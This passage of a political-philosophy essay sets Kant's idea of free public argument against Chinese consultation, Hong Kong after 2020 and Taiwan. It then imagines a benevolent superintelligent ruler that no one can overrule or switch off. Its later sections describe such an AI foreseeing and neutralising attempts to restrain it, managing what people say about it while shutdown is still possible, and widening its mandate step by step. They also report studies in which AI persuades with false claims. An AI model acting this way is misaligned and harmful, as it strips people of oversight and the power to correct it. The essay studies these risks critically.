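Chinese governments have also asked the public for opinions. *Is Consultation the New Normal?* (2017) examined more than a hundred central ministries and provincial governments that publish draft policies online and invite comments. This practice became established under Hu Jintao, and Xi Jinping has championed it. Some local governments went much further. In 2005 the township of Zeguo, in Zhejiang province, brought together a random sample of residents to discuss thirty proposed public works, and its leaders then funded the ones the residents had rated highest.

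Baogang He and Mark Warren named this combination in *Authoritarian Deliberation* (2011). Deliberation, as they use the word, is discussion in which people influence each other and the government by giving reasons. Democracy concerns who holds the power to decide. The two usually go together in political theory, but He and Warren argued that a government can let people's reasons influence what it does without giving anyone outside it the power to make it act on them. This closely matches what Kant praised in Frederick, at least on a generous view of Frederick.

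He and Warren saw two ways this arrangement might develop. In one, consultation leads to democracy. People who have discussed a township's budget gain experience and confidence and come to expect a say, and a government that has justified itself by listening finds it hard to stop. This is close to Kant's theory. In the other, consultation strengthens authoritarian rule. The government learns what people want, deals with the worst grievances, and can say it has heard everyone, so fewer people feel the need for elections.

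So far the second outcome describes China better. The consultations continued while the Party removed the limit on the president's terms in 2018 and tightened its control of lawyers, universities and the press. This doesn't refute the first outcome, because neither He and Warren nor Kant said when it would happen. The two outcomes are also hard to tell apart early on, as the Zeguo assembly shows. Zeguo's residents had more influence over their sewers and roads than citizens of many democracies have over theirs, which could have led them to want more influence or persuaded them that they already had enough.

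### Being heard and being ignored

Psychologists have tested in the laboratory whether people accept decisions more readily when they have a chance to speak first. E. Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley (1990), in *Voice, Control, and Procedural Justice*, gave 179 undergraduates a task and a goal for how much to complete. Some could give their opinion before the experimenter set the goal, some only afterwards, when it could no longer change the goal, and some not at all.

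The students who spoke beforehand thought the procedure fairest, but those who spoke when it was too late to change the goal still thought it fairer than those who never spoke did. A sense of some control over the goal explained only part of the effect. Lind and others have since argued that people take being heard as a sign that they are respected members of a group, and value this apart from anything it gets them.

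If the effect holds outside the laboratory, a ruler could make people much more willing to accept his decisions without changing any of them. Kant would have disliked this, because he wanted subjects to be convinced by reason, and a student who thinks the goal fair because someone asked for his opinion has learned nothing about whether it is fair. But the students dealt with the experimenter only once, in a short exercise with little at stake. A taxpayer deals with the state for life, and would presumably notice after a few years that his opinions never made any difference.

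Robert Folger and three colleagues had found something closer to the taxpayer's position. In *Effects of "Voice" and Peer Opinions on Responses to Inequity* (1979), they reported that people who did badly could be more dissatisfied if they had been given a say than if they had not, when they learned that somebody else also thought the result unfair. Psychologists call this the frustration effect. It seems to be less common than the opposite effect, in which having a say makes people more satisfied, and the experiments that produced it were also small and artificial.

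A person who complains alone and gets nowhere may suppose that the decision was reasonable. If he reads that thousands of others made the same complaint and were also ignored, he has much better grounds for resentment. Free publication gives him that information, and Chinese censors have often removed it when discussion of a shared grievance surged. So being heard may satisfy people most reliably where they cannot easily find out what everyone else said. That is an extrapolation from students to nations, and Hong Kong is a better place to look for evidence.

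### Hong Kong before and after 2020

Hong Kong had wide freedom of discussion under a government its people did not choose. Governors sent from London ran it until 1997, and voters could not directly elect any of its legislators until 1991. When China took over, it promised to preserve the territory's freedoms and way of life for fifty years. A committee dominated by Beijing's supporters chose the chief executive, and the public directly elected about half of the legislature. Hong Kong ranked 18th in the world in the first press-freedom index from Reporters Without Borders, published in 2002.

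Hong Kong's people used their freedom to criticise the government, and this sometimes changed what it did. In 2003 about half a million people marched against a national security bill. A pro-business party whose votes the government needed then withdrew its support, and the government dropped the bill. In 2012 it gave up a plan to make "national education" compulsory in schools. In 2019 it withdrew a bill that would have allowed extradition to mainland China, after a march that the organisers put at two million people. Newspapers and broadcasters had spread the objections each time, but the government gave way only after crowds had gathered.

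Hong Kong's protesters made no progress on who should govern. The Basic Law, Hong Kong's constitution, names the election of the chief executive by universal suffrage as the ultimate aim. In 2014 Beijing offered a popular vote, but a committee would first have to approve the two or three candidates. Protesters occupied main roads for 79 days, and the legislature rejected the offer the next year. In November 2019, 71% of registered voters voted in elections for district councils, which had very little power, and pro-democracy candidates won control of 17 of the 18.

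Hong Kong gives some support to the middle step of Kant's theory. After long practice in free discussion, its people came to want self-government and organised an impressive campaign for it. But Hong Kong also had independent courts, trade unions, churches and partial elections, so its people already had experience of running things. Kant's footnote of 1793, which says that people become ready for freedom only by trying it, may explain the campaign better than his essay of 1784.

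On 30 June 2020 Beijing imposed a national security law on Hong Kong without putting it to the local legislature. The law sets a maximum penalty of life imprisonment for secession, subversion, terrorism and collusion with foreign forces. In June 2021 *Apple Daily*, the main pro-democracy newspaper, closed after police arrested its executives and the authorities froze its assets, and the news site Stand News closed that December. Beijing also cut the directly elected seats in the legislature to 20 out of 90 and had every candidate vetted. Turnout at the next legislative election was 30%, down from 58% in 2016.

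Reporters Without Borders ranked Hong Kong 80th out of 180 in 2021 and 148th in 2022. It had changed its method in between, so the size of the fall is not exact, but the closures alone would justify a large one. In 2025 Hong Kong stood at 140th. The fall from 18th to 80th is also worth noticing, because most of it came before the security law. (Rankings depend on how other countries do, and the index covered fewer of them in 2002.)

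Beijing's defenders say that the protesters ended the arrangement themselves. In 2019 some of them broke into the legislature, threw petrol bombs and fought the police for months, and Kant, who required obedience and condemned all rebellion, would not have excused that. This is a fair point about the violence, but it does not explain why the authorities also prosecuted people for holding an unofficial primary in July 2020. About 600,000 residents voted in it to choose pro-democracy candidates, who hoped to win a majority and block the budget. In November 2024 a court sentenced 45 of those involved to between four and ten years in prison.

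Kant said that a ruler must have a large army and be unafraid of phantoms to allow free debate. China had the army in 2020, but its leaders plainly thought that public argument in Hong Kong had become dangerous, and they were probably right that it threatened their control. Kant's arrangement is stable only as long as debate doesn't make people want to govern themselves, even though that was the purpose of allowing debate.

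### From arguing to governing

The obedience Kant's bargain requires may make public argument less effective. County officials in China replied more often to complaints that included a hint of collective action, and Hong Kong's government withdrew its bills after mass marches. Criticism alone gave rulers information and got critics some replies. Kant's subjects may publish their criticism but must obey, so they have few other ways to put pressure on their rulers.

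Kant could answer that obedience does not rule out a peaceful march or a joint petition. But his 1784 essay never says that subjects may assemble or form associations to press for political change. In light of the Chinese evidence, this looks like a serious omission, because a ruler could grant all the freedom to publish that Kant describes and still prevent people from acting on what they read.

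Taiwan reached self-government by a different route. The Nationalist Party ruled it under martial law from 1949 to 1987, and censors regularly banned opposition magazines. But the party allowed local elections, which independent politicians used to build a following. In September 1986 they founded an opposition party, and although this was still illegal, the government decided not to suppress it. Taiwan elected its president by popular vote for the first time in 1996. Its people had far less freedom of the pen than Hong Kong's but much more practice in winning and holding office. American pressure, economic growth and the choices of President Chiang Ching-kuo also mattered, so this comparison alone can't show which freedom counts for more.

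Free discussion still seems to do something that organisation alone would not. Without it, Hong Kong's residents could hardly have found out how many of them objected to the same bill, or worked out what they wanted instead. But discussion could not give the rulers a reason to back down. The government had one in 2003 because it needed a few more votes in its own legislature, whereas Beijing needed no votes in Hong Kong in 2020.

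## What changes when the ruler is a superintelligence

Even so, Beijing needed police officers to make the arrests in Hong Kong and judges to pass the sentences, while a superintelligence might not need people for either.

Suppose a superintelligence governs all human beings and wants them to do well. It censors nothing and publishes every decision with its reasons. It also has the final say on everything, and no court, parliament, army or referendum can overrule it or switch it off. It may leave some decisions to people, such as a town's choice of bus routes or a patient's choice between two treatments, but it can take them back whenever it thinks best.

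*From Slaves to Synths* (2026), a law paper on superintelligence and legal personality, separates the control problem from the alignment problem. Control concerns whether people could contain or switch off a system more capable than themselves, and alignment concerns whether its goals would stay consistent with human values. This section makes the generous assumption that alignment has succeeded, though people have lost control. Nobody knows how to guarantee alignment, but a malevolent ruler would be a plain tyrant and would raise no interesting question about Kant.

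The word "sovereign" for such a system comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), an oracle only answers questions, a genie carries out a command and then waits for another, and a sovereign acts on its own in pursuit of goals that may be very long-range. *Superintelligence 15*, an online reading group's guide to the chapter, notes that a sovereign need not rule the world, since an AI that did an office job on its own initiative would count. The ruler imagined here is a sovereign in Bostrom's sense that also holds the powers of a king.

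Nobody has to build a superintelligence this way. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) considers it theoretically possible to separate great intelligence from the pursuit of long-term goals, and describes systems that would only explain and predict. But it also classes an oracle that answers people's questions as an agent, one that acts on the world through text. Bostrom thought the difference between genies and sovereigns was small. The difference between an oracle and a ruler could be just as small, because a government that always followed its oracle's advice would have handed over its power without saying so.

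No superintelligence existed in October 2026. *What can we say about the cosmic host*, a post on the forum LessWrong, likens the study of superintelligence to the study of alien life, which has nothing to experiment on, and calls much of the writing informed speculation. In a comparison with Frederick, only the claims about the superintelligence are speculative.

### A ruler nobody can threaten

Frederick's soldiers made it safe for him to allow debate, but they were people, and his power lasted only as long as they obeyed him. A superintelligence that controlled its own machines would not depend on human soldiers. *From Slaves to Synths* notes that licences, liability and sanctions all presume that the state can compel obedience, but a superintelligence might foresee and neutralise any attempt to restrain it.

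A superintelligent ruler would have less reason than any king to fear published criticism. Chinese censors worried less about criticism than about crowds, but a secure superintelligence could ignore crowds too. It would lose nothing by letting its subjects publish plans to overthrow it and hold meetings to discuss them. It could therefore allow free debate more dependably than Frederick, who restored censorship within three years of relaxing it.

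The danger would be greatest early in a superintelligence's rule, while people could still switch it off, because it would then have a motive to manage what they said about it.

The same security removes the pressure that was supposed to change the government. Neither a need for trade and soldiers nor a crowd in the streets would force a superintelligence to change course. It could read every complaint and act only on those it judged to be right. In *The sole palladium of the people's rights*, Tafani reads Kant's freedom of the pen as a counterpower that lets a people monitor the state, judge it and ultimately overturn it. Under a superintelligence, people could still monitor and judge the state, but they could not overturn it.

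Kant denied that subjects may overturn a ruler's decisions, and his 1793 argument makes a superintelligent ruler look less unusual. He said that nobody may coerce the head of state, because anyone with the right to do so would be the real head of state, and if that person could be coerced too, the chain of authority would never end. On this view, Frederick's subjects had no more right to coerce him than a superintelligence's subjects would have to coerce it.

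But a human ruler could still face rebellion. In the same essay, Kant remarks that the British constitution does not say what the people may do if the king breaks the settlement of 1688, so they tacitly keep rebellion in reserve. He meant this as proof that no constitution can contain a right to rebel. It also shows that people can rebel whatever their constitution says, and every human ruler has had to govern with that in mind. A superintelligent ruler could make rebellion impossible as well as illegal.

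### No officer, no tax official, no clergyman

The private use of reason exists because governments need people to operate what Kant called a "certain mechanism". A superintelligence could do that work itself, leaving almost nothing for the private use of reason to apply to.

People would gain something if real machines replaced the human parts of the mechanism. Nobody would have to teach a creed he doubted, collect a tax he thought unjust or fire on a crowd. Someone in Hamann's position could take off the slave's smock that Hamann complained of wearing at home. The change might even seem a quick way to make people "more than a machine", as Kant had hoped.

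But the people in the mechanism sometimes refused to act. Zedlitz would not sentence the judges in 1779. The judges who tried the clergyman Schulz were willing to let him go on preaching, and the theologians at Königsberg decided that Kant's book on religion was not theirs to censor. None of these men overthrew a ruler, and the king still got his way twice, but he had to do it openly and in his own name. A ruler who works through other people depends on their consent in small ways every day. A superintelligence could keep human officials out of kindness, but if their refusals changed nothing, they would not hold posts in Kant's sense.

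Ordinary obedience would change too. Kant's taxpayer could refuse to hand over his money and go to prison. If the ruler deducts the tax directly, the taxpayer has no opportunity to obey or refuse. A superintelligence might carry out many of its decisions this way, making disobedience impossible instead of forbidden. The command "Only obey!" would then have little meaning, because people could not disobey.

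Public argument would probably suffer as well. When Kant's officer and tax official write for the public as scholars, they draw on what they learned in their posts. The officer can publish useful remarks on errors in the military service because he has served, and the tax official knows from his work how the salt tax affects a poor household. If nobody held such posts, critics would know the government only from outside, through whatever it chose to publish.

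### A ruler without an heir

A superintelligence need not die, so it would not need a successor. After Frederick died, his nephew's minister Wöllner restricted religious debate, but a superintelligence that was tolerant in its first year might still be tolerant in its thousandth. This is an advantage over Kant's arrangement, whose weakest point was the succession.

A ruler's death also ended bad policies, and Frederick William II's death in 1797 released Kant from his promise of silence. A promise to a ruler who never died would bind the person who made it for life. An immortal ruler could also change, either by revising its own goals or because its makers had left in a flaw that took a century to show. Its subjects would then in effect have a new ruler, though the old one had not died.

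Kant wrote in 1793 that any constitution that has lasted long enough, whatever its faults, accustoms people to judge their happiness and their rights by the peaceful state of affairs they already have, so that they prefer that state to the dangerous task of seeking a better one. He was thinking of constitutions that had lasted for generations. One that worked well and never ended would have this effect far more strongly, without anyone intending it.

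### Above the grammarians

Kant reminded monarchs that Caesar is not above the grammarians, since rank does not make a king right about grammar or theology. The proverb would not apply to a superintelligence, because it would know more about grammar than the grammarians do.

Frederick's rescript of 1784 barred criticism by private persons on the ground that they did not know all the circumstances. This was a weak excuse for a king, because his ministers were often no wiser than the people who wrote about them, and he could have published the circumstances if he had wanted informed critics. A superintelligence could truthfully say that its critics did not know all the circumstances.

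Kant's most practical reason for the freedom of the pen is that the ruler needs to hear about his mistakes. This reason is weaker when the ruler is a superintelligence. A superintelligence would still make mistakes, even if it forecast better than any human being, but its human critics would seldom find them, much as a strong chess program can lose a game without any grandmaster being able to say where it went wrong.

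Subjects know some things that a ruler may not, such as what it is like to live under a particular rule in a particular place. A superintelligent ruler could learn these things from what they write or by watching them. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) argues that predicting people's behaviour on a large scale requires observing them across parts of life that they normally keep separate, which destroys the trust that depends on the separation. The paper treats this as a limit on what an AI may do, rather than a drawback to weigh against efficiency. A superintelligence that ignored the limit would not need its subjects to write to it, but one that respected it would still need to hear from them, and some of Kant's argument would survive.

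Kant also argued that each person needs to be convinced by reason that the ruler's commands are right. This argument applies even to a ruler who makes no mistakes, but it requires that people can follow the ruler's reasons.

### Six tests of an authority

Tony Rost, who runs an organisation that studies how to govern advanced AI, argues in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (April 2026) that theories of government have always assumed that rulers and ruled have roughly equal minds, a condition he calls cognitive comparability. Ministers may be cleverer or better informed than voters, but they think with the same kind of brain, and a voter who took enough trouble could follow their reasoning.

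To show what depends on this assumption, Rost assembles six tests for any governing body. He tries each on an existing institution, then applies all six to a superintelligence that holds public authority.

| Test | What it asks | Existing institution | Rost's verdict on a superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Can it justify its power to the people under it? | A sentencing algorithm in Wisconsin | Fails; needs new theory |
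| Accountability | Must it explain itself, and can anyone penalise it? | Central banks | Fails for now; technical progress might help |
| Corrigibility | Can people correct it or shut it down? | The Roman dictator | Unsolved; depends on technical research |
| Non-domination | Can people effectively contest its power? | The European Commission | Fails; needs new theory |
| Subsidiarity | Does it act only where lower levels of government cannot? | The EU's "yellow card" for national parliaments | Fails; better institutions might help |
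| Resilience | Can the rest of government carry on if it breaks down? | Financial regulation after 2008 | Fails; better institutions might help |

Four of these failures are structural, meaning they would persist however engineers built the system, but Rost thinks clever design might fix two of them. For example, several superintelligences that checked each other would remove the single point of failure, and independent courts might enforce the limits of the system's mandate. He doesn't think design can fix the failures of legitimacy and non-domination, because the theories behind those tests lack an account of what a justification is when its audience cannot follow it, or of what it means to contest a ruler who outperforms everyone who contests it.

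The human examples show how much the tests normally rely on other people. A Roman dictator took full power in an emergency for at most six months. Cincinnatus, appointed in 458 BC, won his war and resigned after sixteen days. His fellow Romans expected him to go home and could make trouble for him if he didn't. A superintelligent sovereign might also give its power back, and Rost leaves open the possibility that it would accept limits because it saw good reasons to, but the decision would be entirely its own.

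Rost's most useful finding is that a superintelligent ruler could fail the tests of legitimacy, accountability and non-domination all at once. A central bank may deliberate in secret, but its governors must still answer questions from legislators, who can decline to reappoint them, so weakness in one check leaves the others in place. All of these checks, however, require overseers who can tell whether the bank is doing well. If the governed cannot follow a superintelligence's reasoning, they cannot assess its justifications, judge its performance or mount an effective challenge to its decisions.

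Kant's bargain relies heavily on a single check, published criticism. If Rost is right, the subjects of a superintelligence lose the ability to examine its decisions for the same reason they lose the ability to challenge them, so closer scrutiny could not make up for having a ruler nobody can remove.

Rost himself raises the obvious objection that a superintelligence was bound to fail his tests, because he took them from democratic and republican theory and applied them to something he had defined as beyond human understanding. He replies that the tests give mixed results for existing institutions. This shows that the tests can distinguish between human institutions, but not that a superintelligence could ever have passed them. His better reply is that each failure may reveal a fault in the theory as easily as in the ruler, which is why he asks for new theory in two cases.

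The authority that Rost examines is also much weaker than the sovereign in this case. It has a limited mandate, such as checking compliance with treaties, and human governments keep every power they have not expressly given it. They can suspend, replace or dissolve it, and they must renew its mandate at intervals. A ruler with the last word on everything is under none of these restrictions. It fails on corrigibility by definition, and it leaves the lower levels of government no powers that they hold by right.

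His account suggests how people could get from one to the other without a coup. A majority might support each step. Legislatures see the system doing well in its first field and give it another. A pandemic or a financial crash pushes it beyond its mandate, and people approve afterwards because it handled the crisis well. Problems in one field spread into others, and the system extends its work to deal with them.

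### Hidden reasons and reasons no one could follow

Rost's verdict on legitimacy depends on distinguishing two ways reasoning can be inaccessible. The first, which he calls opacity, occurs when reasoning is hidden but people could follow it if they could see it. His example is COMPAS, a program that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider its scores as long as they were warned about its limitations. COMPAS is a simple statistical model, and its workings were secret only because its maker claimed them as a trade secret. Later research found that it predicted no better than untrained volunteers who knew very little about each case.

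Reasoning can be published in full and still be impossible for people to understand. A determined reader can understand a judge's two-hundred-page opinion because the judge and the reader think alike. Rost expects a superintelligence to be different, because its advantage as a ruler would come from thinking in ways that people cannot. If it had to restrict itself to reasoning they could follow, it would lose that advantage.

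This argument overlooks that discovering something is often much harder than checking it. A good student may need only an afternoon to verify a mathematical proof that nobody found for a century, and a doctor can explain a diagnosis that the patient would never have reached. A superintelligence might use its full powers to find a policy and then explain the case for it in a way people could follow. Rost accepts that if opacity turns out to be the only problem, legitimacy no longer belongs in the group that needs new theory.

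Political decisions are less like proofs, though. Whether to raise the pension age depends on thousands of facts and forecasts, and on how much weight to give people who are not yet born. The ruler could publish a readable summary, but it would have to choose what to include. The reading group's guide raises this difficulty about Bostrom's suggestion that a genie or sovereign could describe its plans before acting. The future is too large to describe in full, so the system must point out what people might object to, which it can do only if it already suspects they would object. If it has misunderstood what they care about, its summary will leave out what they needed to know.

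A ruler that promised to publish its decisions with reasons might give its real reasons in a form people can test, a simplified version, or a complete account that is impossible to follow. Only the first would support the kind of public debate Kant had in mind. With the others, people would have to start from the fact that the ruler had decided and work out what to do from there. On Onora O'Neill's reading of Kant, that is private reasoning because it takes an authority for granted, so everyone would be reasoning as Kant's officer does on duty, even at home or in print.

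*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) adds that people find a decision arbitrary if nobody can give them a justification they understand, even when the decision is correct. A ruler that was always right could therefore still lose its subjects' trust if they could not understand its reasons. A separate problem is whether a ruler far better at arguing than its subjects could win back their trust by persuasion.

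### Following a ruler without understanding it

People often follow directions they don't understand, and they are often right to. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz based a theory of authority on this, and his theory gives the superintelligence its best defence. In *The Problem of Authority*, Raz asks how anyone could be justified in subjecting his will to someone else's. His answer, the service conception, is that an authority is legitimate when it helps people act on reasons they already have.

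*Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability* (Placani, 2021) explains Raz's theory of authority with the example of a yacht club whose board bans inflatable water toys from the marina. A member may not care about water toys, but she wants the club to run well, and the board can judge better than she can what the marina needs. She will serve her own purposes better by following the rule than by deciding about each toy herself. Raz calls this the normal justification thesis. Once the board has ruled, its decision replaces her own weighing of the arguments, much as a court's verdict settles a dispute.

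The board does not have to explain itself for this to work. A benevolent superintelligence would seem to meet the conditions of Raz's theory easily. People already want to avoid epidemics and keep their savings, and if they would do both better by following its directions, then it has authority over them in those matters. Daniel Viehoff argues in *Authority and Expertise* that no expert has general authority over a whole political community, because different citizens have reason to follow different experts or none. A superintelligence could remove this difficulty by being the best guide for everybody on nearly everything.

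Raz adds two further conditions. The independence condition requires that getting the right answer be more important than deciding for oneself. This is probably true of water toys and the dose of a medicine, but much less clearly true of whom to marry, what to believe or how to bring up a child. Some readers find a similar division in Kant, who lets people rely on others about matters of experience but not about their duties.

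Kant would have added happiness to the list of things people must decide for themselves. In 1793 he described a government as benevolent as a father, whose subjects must wait, like young children, for the head of state to judge how they ought to be happy. He called it the greatest despotism imaginable, without claiming that the father would judge badly. On Raz's account, a superintelligence could have a great deal of authority over vaccines and bridges and very little over how people should live, but the ruler in this case makes the final decision on both.

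The other condition is that people must be able to know, or at least reliably believe, that the authority is legitimate. They must be able to judge its record, but they needn't follow its reasoning. Patients can judge a medicine without knowing how it works, because trials compare people who took it with people who didn't. *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2022) discusses the objection that AI could be judged the same way, so that measured accuracy would make explanations unnecessary. Part of the objection is that nobody really knows why human beings decide as they do either.

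Rost thinks Raz offers the most promising route to a legitimate superintelligence, but also thinks the ruler's record would be very hard to judge. People would need to know what would have happened without it, and its decisions would have changed everything they might use for comparison. It could also anticipate and shape the measures they would use. Outsiders can check a central bank against its inflation target, but a ruler responsible for everything has no such target, and it might be the only one able to tell whether a proposed target captured what people valued.

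Part of this seems solvable. A ruler who wanted people to be able to check its record could leave some countries to govern themselves and let statisticians compare the results. The ruler would choose the countries and could end the arrangement, so the comparison would never be fully independent, but it would be much better than nothing. The arrangement would also keep some people in practice at governing.

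Comparison doesn't help when people disagree about what counts as doing well. Placani argues, against Raz, that the idea of acting better on one's reasons can be too vague to settle whether an authority has improved anything, and that people may have no way to weigh a better decision against the value of making it themselves. She also thinks that Raz's test gives people grounds only for acting as if an authority were legitimate, not for believing that it is. A subject of the superintelligence might sensibly go along with it for years in this way, as most of Frederick's subjects went along with him because doing so had worked out so far.

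### What makes it boss

Even if the superintelligence had an excellent record that everyone could see, the philosopher David Estlund would not accept that it had a right to rule. In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, he grants that some political decisions are better than others and that some people know better than others which decisions those are. He denies that this knowledge gives anyone a right to be obeyed. "You might be correct," he writes, "but what makes you boss?" He calls the inference from knowing better to having a right to be obeyed the expert/boss fallacy.

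The point has unusual force here because the more common defences of democracy would fail. *Estlund on Epistocracy* (2012), a critical article on Estlund's view, sets out the argument he opposes: political questions have true answers, a small elite knows them, and those who know the answers should rule, so the elite should rule. Many democrats reply that political questions are matters of taste, or that no elite knows more than the public does. The second reply would be hopeless if the elite were a superintelligence. Estlund instead denies that knowing the answers gives anyone the right to rule, and the inference he rejects is no stronger for a superintelligence than for an economist.

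Estlund debated Bryan Caplan, who thought economists should have more say than ordinary voters. In Cato Unbound's *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (2006), Estlund argued that some reasonable citizens could doubt that economists know best, so no one could use that claim to justify ruling over all citizens. Caplan answered that majorities boss people around too. Estlund agreed in Cato Unbound's *On Bosses* (2006), and said that some bosses are legitimate, though it takes more than knowing best to make them so.

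Some reasonable doubts about the superintelligence would fade. If its bridges stayed up for fifty years, nobody could sensibly question its engineering. Doubts about its fairness would last longer, because people who agree on every fact still disagree about what the young owe the old. Estlund's question also concerns more than results. *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* similarly argues that showing a decision to be justified leaves open whether the right body made it in the right way. *Legitimacy, Democracy and Razian Authority* concludes that Raz's test does not capture what makes a democratic government legitimate.

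According to *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet*, a blog post by Caplan, the political philosopher Jason Brennan agrees that expertise does not entitle anyone to rule. But Brennan holds that incompetence disqualifies people from ruling, so uninformed and irrational voters should not have a vote. A defender of the superintelligence could say that all human beings are incompetent compared with such a ruler.

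That would stretch Brennan's principle, because people who had run a country tolerably well would not become incompetent when a superintelligence arrived that could do it better. The defender could reply that standards rise, and that a surgeon who was good enough in 1850 would lose his licence today. But revoking his licence doesn't give the best surgeon in the world the right to operate on people who have refused.

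## Whether people still think for themselves when the ruler argues better

The subjects of a superintelligent ruler would still be free to publish, but Kant would have asked whether they were thinking for themselves when they did. Lifting censorship does not end what he called self-incurred immaturity, since a man can buy every pamphlet in Berlin and still believe whichever one his pastor recommends.

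A superintelligence would be a more tempting guardian than any Kant described, because it could cost nothing, answer at once and usually be right. It might persuade people to agree with it, or they might ask it what to think before thinking about the question themselves. They might also accept conclusions they had no way to check. All of this could happen under complete freedom of speech. Researchers have studied each possibility with existing AI systems, but these systems are not superintelligent and do not govern anyone.

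### Talking people round

The most thorough test of whether AI argues better than people is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026, revised from a version released in June). The researchers ran four experiments with 6,923 people. In three of them, each person rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a persuader, usually for about 15 minutes, and then rated it again. Participants were not told whether the persuader was a human or an AI. The researchers compared the change in their ratings with that of people who had chatted with an AI about something non-political.

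Ordinary people recruited online shifted opinions by 4.7 points, professional canvassers by 6.9, and the best performers from an earlier persuasion tournament by 7.2. Fifty-six elite debaters, including four world champions, shifted them by 8.3 points, even though they had chosen the topics and the researchers had paid them to prepare. The AI systems, which included versions of Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok, averaged about 13. Then 43 of the debaters spent eight hours with a coaching tool that showed them what the AI would have said in their place. They reached 9.7 points, an improvement small enough to be due to chance.

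The AI seems to have won by saying more. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the restricted one made about 12. The number of claims predicted how far opinions moved, and false claims worked about as well as true ones. People could hardly tell them apart, since persuaders who made more false claims seemed to them only slightly more dishonest.

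An earlier study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), tested 19 models on 76,977 people and 707 political issues, and checked 466,769 of the models' claims. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and better instructions made it up to 27% more persuasive. These methods made far more difference than tailoring arguments to the individual or using a larger model. Where they made a model more persuasive, they also made it less accurate.

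Kant would not have objected to persuasion, because he wanted subjects to be convinced by reasons. Someone who changes his mind about a tax after learning a new fact about it is doing what a pamphleteer hopes for. But if false claims work as well as true ones, people are responding to something besides the merits of the case, perhaps the number of points in its favour. Neither "believe whoever makes the most claims" nor "believe your pastor" could be a universal principle by Kant's test of 1786. An honest superintelligence would make only true claims, so its subjects might end up holding correct opinions for a bad reason.

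These experiments are much weaker evidence about lasting changes in belief. In September 2026 the researchers asked the participants to rate the proposals again, typically ten months after the conversation, and 2,782 did so. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. In the fourth experiment, on charitable giving, Claude had persuaded people to give Save the Children 21 pence more of a £1 bonus than a comparison group gave, while professional fundraisers had persuaded people to give 7 pence more. When the researchers offered a new bonus about four and a half months later, they could detect neither effect.

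One conversation, then, has little lasting effect. But a ruler could talk to the same people every day for decades, and Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether repeated conversations would sustain or strengthen the effect.

The experiments also cannot show what would happen to a public debate. Each participant heard one stranger argue one side with nobody to disagree, whereas in Kant's reading public somebody would have answered. The experiments did not measure how a ruler could steer discussion without trying to change anyone's mind on a particular question, for instance by choosing which subjects people hear about or writing the summary that everyone reads.

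### Asking before thinking

People can start conversations with a ruler themselves, as hundreds of millions already do each week with general-purpose chatbots. Some of these conversations are about politics, and they can shift people's views even when nobody has told the chatbot to persuade.

*Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani et al., 2025) describes an experiment on dependence in which nearly a thousand Turkish high school students practised mathematics. Some used a chatbot much like ChatGPT, some used a version that teachers had helped design to give hints instead of answers, and the rest had only their books and notes. Students with the ordinary chatbot did 48% better in practice than those without AI but 17% worse in an exam that everyone took unaided, and they did not realise that the chatbot had set them back. Students with the hint-giving version did even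 better in practice, and almost as well in the exam as those who had practised without AI.

The ordinary chatbot resembles Kant's walking cart. The hint-giving version is evidence that the harm depends on how the helper behaves, and that a very capable helper can leave people no less able than before. But the subject was school mathematics, where an exam soon shows who has learned something, and citizens take no such exam on whether they can still judge a law.

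*The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Hao-Ping Lee and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 319 people who used AI at work. People who were more confident in the AI reported thinking less critically about the task, while people who were more confident in themselves reported thinking more critically. The survey relied on self-reports, so it cannot show that trusting an AI causes people to think less. If it does, a superintelligence that deserved more confidence than today's systems would make the problem worse.

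Other results are more encouraging. Lennart Luettgau and colleagues (2026) found that *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*. So people who ask an AI about politics need not end up worse informed, though knowing more is not the same as judging for oneself. Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) found that *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*. Kant would still have disliked the deference, since morality was the subject on which he most objected to guardians.

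Players of board games have improved through exposure to AI that can beat the best human beings, which is perhaps the best reason to hope that living under a superior mind would sharpen people's own. But a Go player must still choose his own moves, and he finds out whether he has won. A subject who asks a superintelligence which tax is fair gets an answer without working anything out, and may never learn whether it was a good one. Under Kant's king, the taxpayer at least had to form his own opinion before he could publish it. None of these studies followed people for years or tested their political judgement, so they can only suggest how a lifetime of asking a superintelligence first would affect that judgement.

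### The proof nobody had read

People would sometimes be unable to check a conclusion, however hard they tried. Tony Rost expects much of a superintelligence's reasoning to be impossible for people to follow, and mathematics now has something close to an example. The Navier–Stokes problem is whether a smooth flow always stays smooth under the equations that describe how fluids move. On 8 September 2026 the AI company OpenAI published *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, which announced a proof that a smooth flow can break down in a finite time.

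In *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026), Alexander Gamburd, a mathematician at the City University of New York, considers what this does to Kant's ideal. He reports that some ten thousand AI agents produced the proof in 88 hours. It filled 166 pages and came with 616,000 lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. He finished the essay on 20 September and writes that, as far as anyone had said publicly, no human had read the proof in full.

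Gamburd argues that mathematics mattered to the Enlightenment as evidence that its programme was possible. The validity of a geometric proof doesn't depend on the rank of the person stating it, and a patient peasant can follow it as well as a prince. He distinguishes a demonstration, which shows a person why something is true, from a certificate, which makes it certain without showing why. For three centuries, he says, mathematicians hardly needed the distinction, because the only way to make a theorem certain was to show a person why it was true.

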